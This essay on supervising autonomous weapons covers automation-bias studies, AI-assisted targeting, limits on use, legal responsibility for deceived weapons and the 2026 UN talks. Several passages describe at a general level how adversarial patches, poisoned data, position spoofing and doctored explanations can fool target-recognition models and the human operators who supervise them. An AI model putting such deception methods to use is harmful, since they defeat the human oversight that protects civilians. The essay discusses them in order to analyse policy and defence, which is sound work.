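Nobody can supervise a drone that has lost its communication link, because the operator can no longer see what it sees or call it off. The only remaining protections are those decided before launch, including the drone's automatic fallback behaviour and the limits its commander set. This case matters because armies want autonomy partly so that weapons can keep working when the enemy jams their links.

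The third operator has time to intervene and a working stop button, but can judge the situation only from the deceived system's output. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) defends human control as a "fail-safe" on the grounds that a person would never mistake a bus for an ostrich after the small changes that fool a model. That is true of someone who looks at the image. An operator who sees only a map symbol marked "tank, 94 percent" cannot tell that the object is a bus. Seeing the image will not help either if a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, also fools people.

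Asking the machine to explain its answers may not help much either. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck. The model still labelled it a truck, but its explanation now pointed to the cloudy sky instead of the truck. An attacker who could attach a convincing explanation to a wrong answer would be more dangerous to an operator.

### Automation bias

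Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's advice. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched the instruments of a simulated aircraft and responded to events. One group had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses, and the other did not. The aid was usually right, but the researchers made it fail a few times. Both groups could also see gauges that were always accurate.

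Students who had the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97 percent of those events. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. These mistakes resemble those of a supervisor who overlooks a vehicle that the software has missed, or who approves a strike on a bus because the software has labelled it a tank.

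If supervisors of a weapon did no better than the students, they would catch about 35 percent of wrong recommendations, even with unlimited time and a stop that always worked. The students were not trained operators, and nobody's life depended on their answers, so the real figure could be higher. But they had accurate gauges, which the operator in the third case lacks. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found both kinds of mistake among professional airline pilots, so training alone does not remove the problem.

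In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a larger test with a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and varied the advice people received. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this levelled off among people who knew the most. A short introductory course might therefore leave operators more trusting than before.

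Accountability seems to help. In another experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that participants made fewer of these errors if they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. None of these experiments included an opponent who tried to make the advice wrong at the worst moment. An opponent could also cause so many false alarms that operators stop believing them, as happened with the intrusion warning that was always red.

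### The September 2026 hearing on AI-assisted targeting

Most of the recent American debate about supervision concerns software that helps people choose targets, rather than weapons that choose their own. Such software can produce the third case on a large scale. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised one such program, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in a March video. According to the regional news site KTVZ, he said people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow, but it gave several people a chance to notice something odd.

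The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, announced a hearing for 16 September on accountability, the protection of civilians and the loss of meaningful human control (*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, 2026). The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

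The warning is plausible. An officer who has to review 1,000 detections in an eight-hour shift has about 29 seconds for each, which may be enough to confirm that a picture shows a tank but is hardly enough to find a second source. Still, the evidence from the hearing was testimony rather than measurements, and no one from the Pentagon was on the witness list. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that people make the final decisions to strike, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran*.

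Both statements can be true, since a person can make every final decision and still add very little to the machine's advice. The retired general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that what matters is whether AI supports strike decisions or controls them. The distinction is right, but nobody can tell from an organisation chart which is happening. Better signs would be how often reviewers reject the software's suggestions and whether they catch errors that testers have planted.

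NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported in May that the strike on the Iranian girls' school had killed at least 168 children, and that congressional Democrats were asking whether AI errors or automation bias had contributed. The Pentagon was still investigating. There is no public evidence that anyone deceived the software, but a reviewer too rushed to notice outdated data would probably miss a deliberate deception too.

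Directive 3000.09 covers weapons. A proposal in Congress would also require "some kind of governance" for software that helps plan strikes, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### Limits on place, time and targets

Limits on use are meant to reduce the harm from deceptions that still succeed. The idea has wide support. A UN expert group, the GGE on LAWS, concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's later draft, *Rolling text* (2025), adds a limit on the number of engagements, a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects.

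Some of these limits are easier to defeat than others. A limit on **target type** depends on the recognition software that an adversarial patch attacks. If a weapon may strike only tanks, and an opponent makes it label a bus as a tank, the limit won't prevent it from striking the bus. The limit still helps if other objects are unlikely to resemble the permitted targets by accident. A weapon that attacks only fast objects approaching a ship at low altitude is unlikely to hit a bus, whatever pattern is on the bus.

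A limit on where a weapon may operate depends on its position estimate, which an opponent may be able to spoof. A limit on how long it may operate is harder to defeat because fuel or battery charge can enforce it. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour for 30 minutes can reach any point within 50 kilometres, an area of about 7,850 square kilometres. With fuel for only 10 minutes, it can reach about 870 square kilometres. A false signal cannot extend the drone's range by much, though wind might.

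The **number of engagements** matters most when many weapons share the same software, since 200 drones with one warhead each could make the same mistake 200 times. A commander who sends 10 first and checks what they hit may discover the deception before launching the rest. The draft rightly refers to the scale of the operation, since limiting each drone's engagements would not prevent these repeated mistakes.

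The strongest limit is to use the weapon only where no civilians are present, because even a completely deceived weapon cannot harm civilians there. The commander has to confirm their absence before launch, using sources that do not depend on the same deceived software. This check is more reliable for short missions, since people can enter the area after launch. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes weighing expected civilian harm among the decisions for which militaries are introducing AI. If one wrong label affects both the choice of target and the estimate of harm, the estimate provides no independent protection.

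Amoroso and colleagues see no problem with purely defensive systems that fire at objects, such as the American Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. They even see a humanitarian benefit, because these systems react faster than people can. This suggests that limits on use, more than human supervision, provide the protection. Operators have very little time to intervene, but the systems have a narrow task and do not target people.

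### The military objection

Limits on use may remove much of what makes an autonomous weapon worth having. A commander who knows exactly where the target is, and that no civilians are nearby, could often use an ordinary guided missile. An autonomous weapon is most useful for finding targets that move in places its crew cannot watch. A mobile missile launcher might leave a five-kilometre search area within minutes, and a drone with 10 minutes of fuel might never reach the launcher.

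The objection is also partly about speed. Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, quotes Hegseth telling senators in spring 2026 that AI gives the military an advantage in "targeting cycles". Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, makes a similar point in the KTVZ report. Requiring a person to check a second source for every target would lose some of that advantage. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation, which calls for urgent attention to the spread of autonomous targeting beyond tightly constrained air defence, accepts in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that there is a serious case for military autonomy.

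Limits can also help an opponent who learns about them. If a weapon never fires near civilians, an opponent may park vehicles beside a hospital to protect them. The laws of war forbid using civilians as shields, but some armed groups do it anyway.

The objection is strong against a single strict set of limits for every weapon, but weaker against limits that vary with the mission. A search over open sea or an evacuated front line can be allowed to cover more area and last longer than one near a town, and a defensive weapon on a ship loses little usefulness if it is barred from attacking targets on land. The objection also rests on the value of a weapon that works as intended. If an opponent can deceive the weapon, some of the strikes that a limit prevents would have hit the wrong target.

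A drone without a communications link, though, would be safer but much less useful under tight limits, and nobody could supervise it to make up for looser ones. Whether to use it near civilians then depends mainly on how much risk to bystanders a state will accept for a military advantage.

### Who is responsible when a weapon is deceived

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Amoroso and colleagues start from the worry that it is already unclear how far commanders and operators are responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Deception makes responsibility harder to determine, because a weapon that was understandable and predictable in testing "may abruptly lose these properties" under attack. A commander who relied on genuine test results could still cause an unlawful outcome.

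They conclude that the meaning of human control has to change. The ICRC already wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. They argue that whether a weapon falls into that category depends partly on what an opponent can do to it. They would add a duty to make best efforts against adversarial attacks. They also support a proposal for weapons to record evidence of what their operators did in every engagement, which a treaty organisation could inspect if it had good reason for suspicion.

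One reply is that a new kind of deception may not need new law, because the law already deals with deceived commanders. It generally judges them by the information reasonably available at the time, so an officer who takes all feasible precautions and is still fooled by a ruse has not necessarily committed a crime. The state can remain responsible for its forces even if no individual is guilty.

This reply is strongest when nobody could have expected the deception. A commander who knows that a type of recognition software is easy to deceive has less excuse for using it in a crowded town without other checks. Published research on adversarial attacks may therefore raise the standard of care over time. For that to happen, commanders would have to hear about the weaknesses testers find, which secrecy can prevent.

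Amoroso and colleagues overstate the evidence when they argue that cheap experiments on road signs pave the way for attacks on the battlefield, and that no fix exists for altered inputs or poisoning. Printed patterns have had a much more mixed record outdoors, and some defences now reduce the damage considerably. Their case for caution does not depend on these claims, because misidentifying a school bus would be grave even if it happened rarely.

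Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, examines the legal duties of the person who deceives the weapon. Most deception in war, such as camouflage, smoke and jamming, is lawful and does not reduce the attacker's own duties. The law forbids some tricks, such as perfidy, in which a fighter falsely claims legal protection in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy. A hacker who takes over a weapon and fires it is also an easy case, because the hacker then has an attacker's duties.

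It is harder to decide who the attacker is when the deceiver uses adversarial patches or poisoned data, because the deceiver influences the weapon without commanding it. Kwik worries that each side could call the other the attacker and that nobody would accept responsibility for the dead. He proposes that a deception may count as an attack if the deceiver can foresee that it will cause harm. The main duty to take precautions may then pass from the weapon's user to the deceiver.

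A tank crew that uses a pattern to make a weapon overlook the tank is probably only hiding, even if the weapon then finds another target. In Kwik's example, an army makes a weapon mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market, so that the weapon fires at shoppers instead of soldiers. That army could foresee the deaths, and its act would be hard to treat as mere camouflage under his test.

The test is hard to apply to cases between these examples. Someone who poisons a public data set may foresee that a weapon will one day misidentify something, but not where or when. Spoofing a drone's position raises a similar problem, although Kwik's article focuses on altered inputs and poisoning. If Russia did steer Ukrainian drones towards NATO countries, the result of the test would depend on what Russia could foresee about where they would come down. If it only jammed their navigation to protect its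 own targets, it would be closer to an ordinary defender.

Kwik's proposal faces two serious objections. The first is that a deceiver who knows little about the enemy's software can claim that the result was unforeseeable, so the test might reward ignorance. Courts could answer this by asking what a reasonable person in the deceiver's position would have foreseen. The second is that the weapon's user might try to escape responsibility by blaming the enemy. It would be better for both sides to have duties at once. The army that paints the handbags can be responsible for drawing fire onto a market, and the army that sent an easily deceived weapon there can also be responsible for sending it.

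### The UN talks at the end of 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties told their expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

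JURIST attributes the outcome to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions only Russia as having blocked formal negotiations. Both countries had made their position clear well before the conference. In March the chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, said they would realistically miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement (Al-Monitor, 2026).

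Support for negotiations had been growing. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's draft. During the conference it counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The second count used a looser test, so the difference between the two does not measure growth. Also in August, the Secretary-General and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to letting machines target people by themselves (The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026)).

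The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. The Swiss view has some merit, because the group will now draft an instrument rather than only its elements. But any party can still block a binding result in 2028. On 24 November, Spoljaric (2026), in *ICRC president*, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control.

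States are closer to agreeing on what the text should say than on its legal force. The December 2025 draft, whose wording the group had provisionally agreed, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", realistic testing and measures against automation bias. It bans the use of weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the draft, people and states remain responsible because they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. Turkey said in September that such language creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

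The wording would allow quite different degrees of supervision, because under it states should make sure that they can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A drone that has lost its link could meet this with a timer that destroys or disables it, although nobody could stop it before then. That may be a reasonable compromise for a short mission over empty ground, but it would be a poor safeguard over a town.

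The draft does not mention an opponent who deceives the weapon, although the expert group's 2019 guiding principles did refer to hacking and data spoofing. States could read the rules on testing and on anticipating effects as covering deception, but a state could also test a weapon only under ordinary conditions and claim to have complied. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists a revised draft from June 2026 and a final report from the group. When the experts resume in 2027, they could add a requirement to test against deliberate interference, which would be useful whether or not the instrument is binding.
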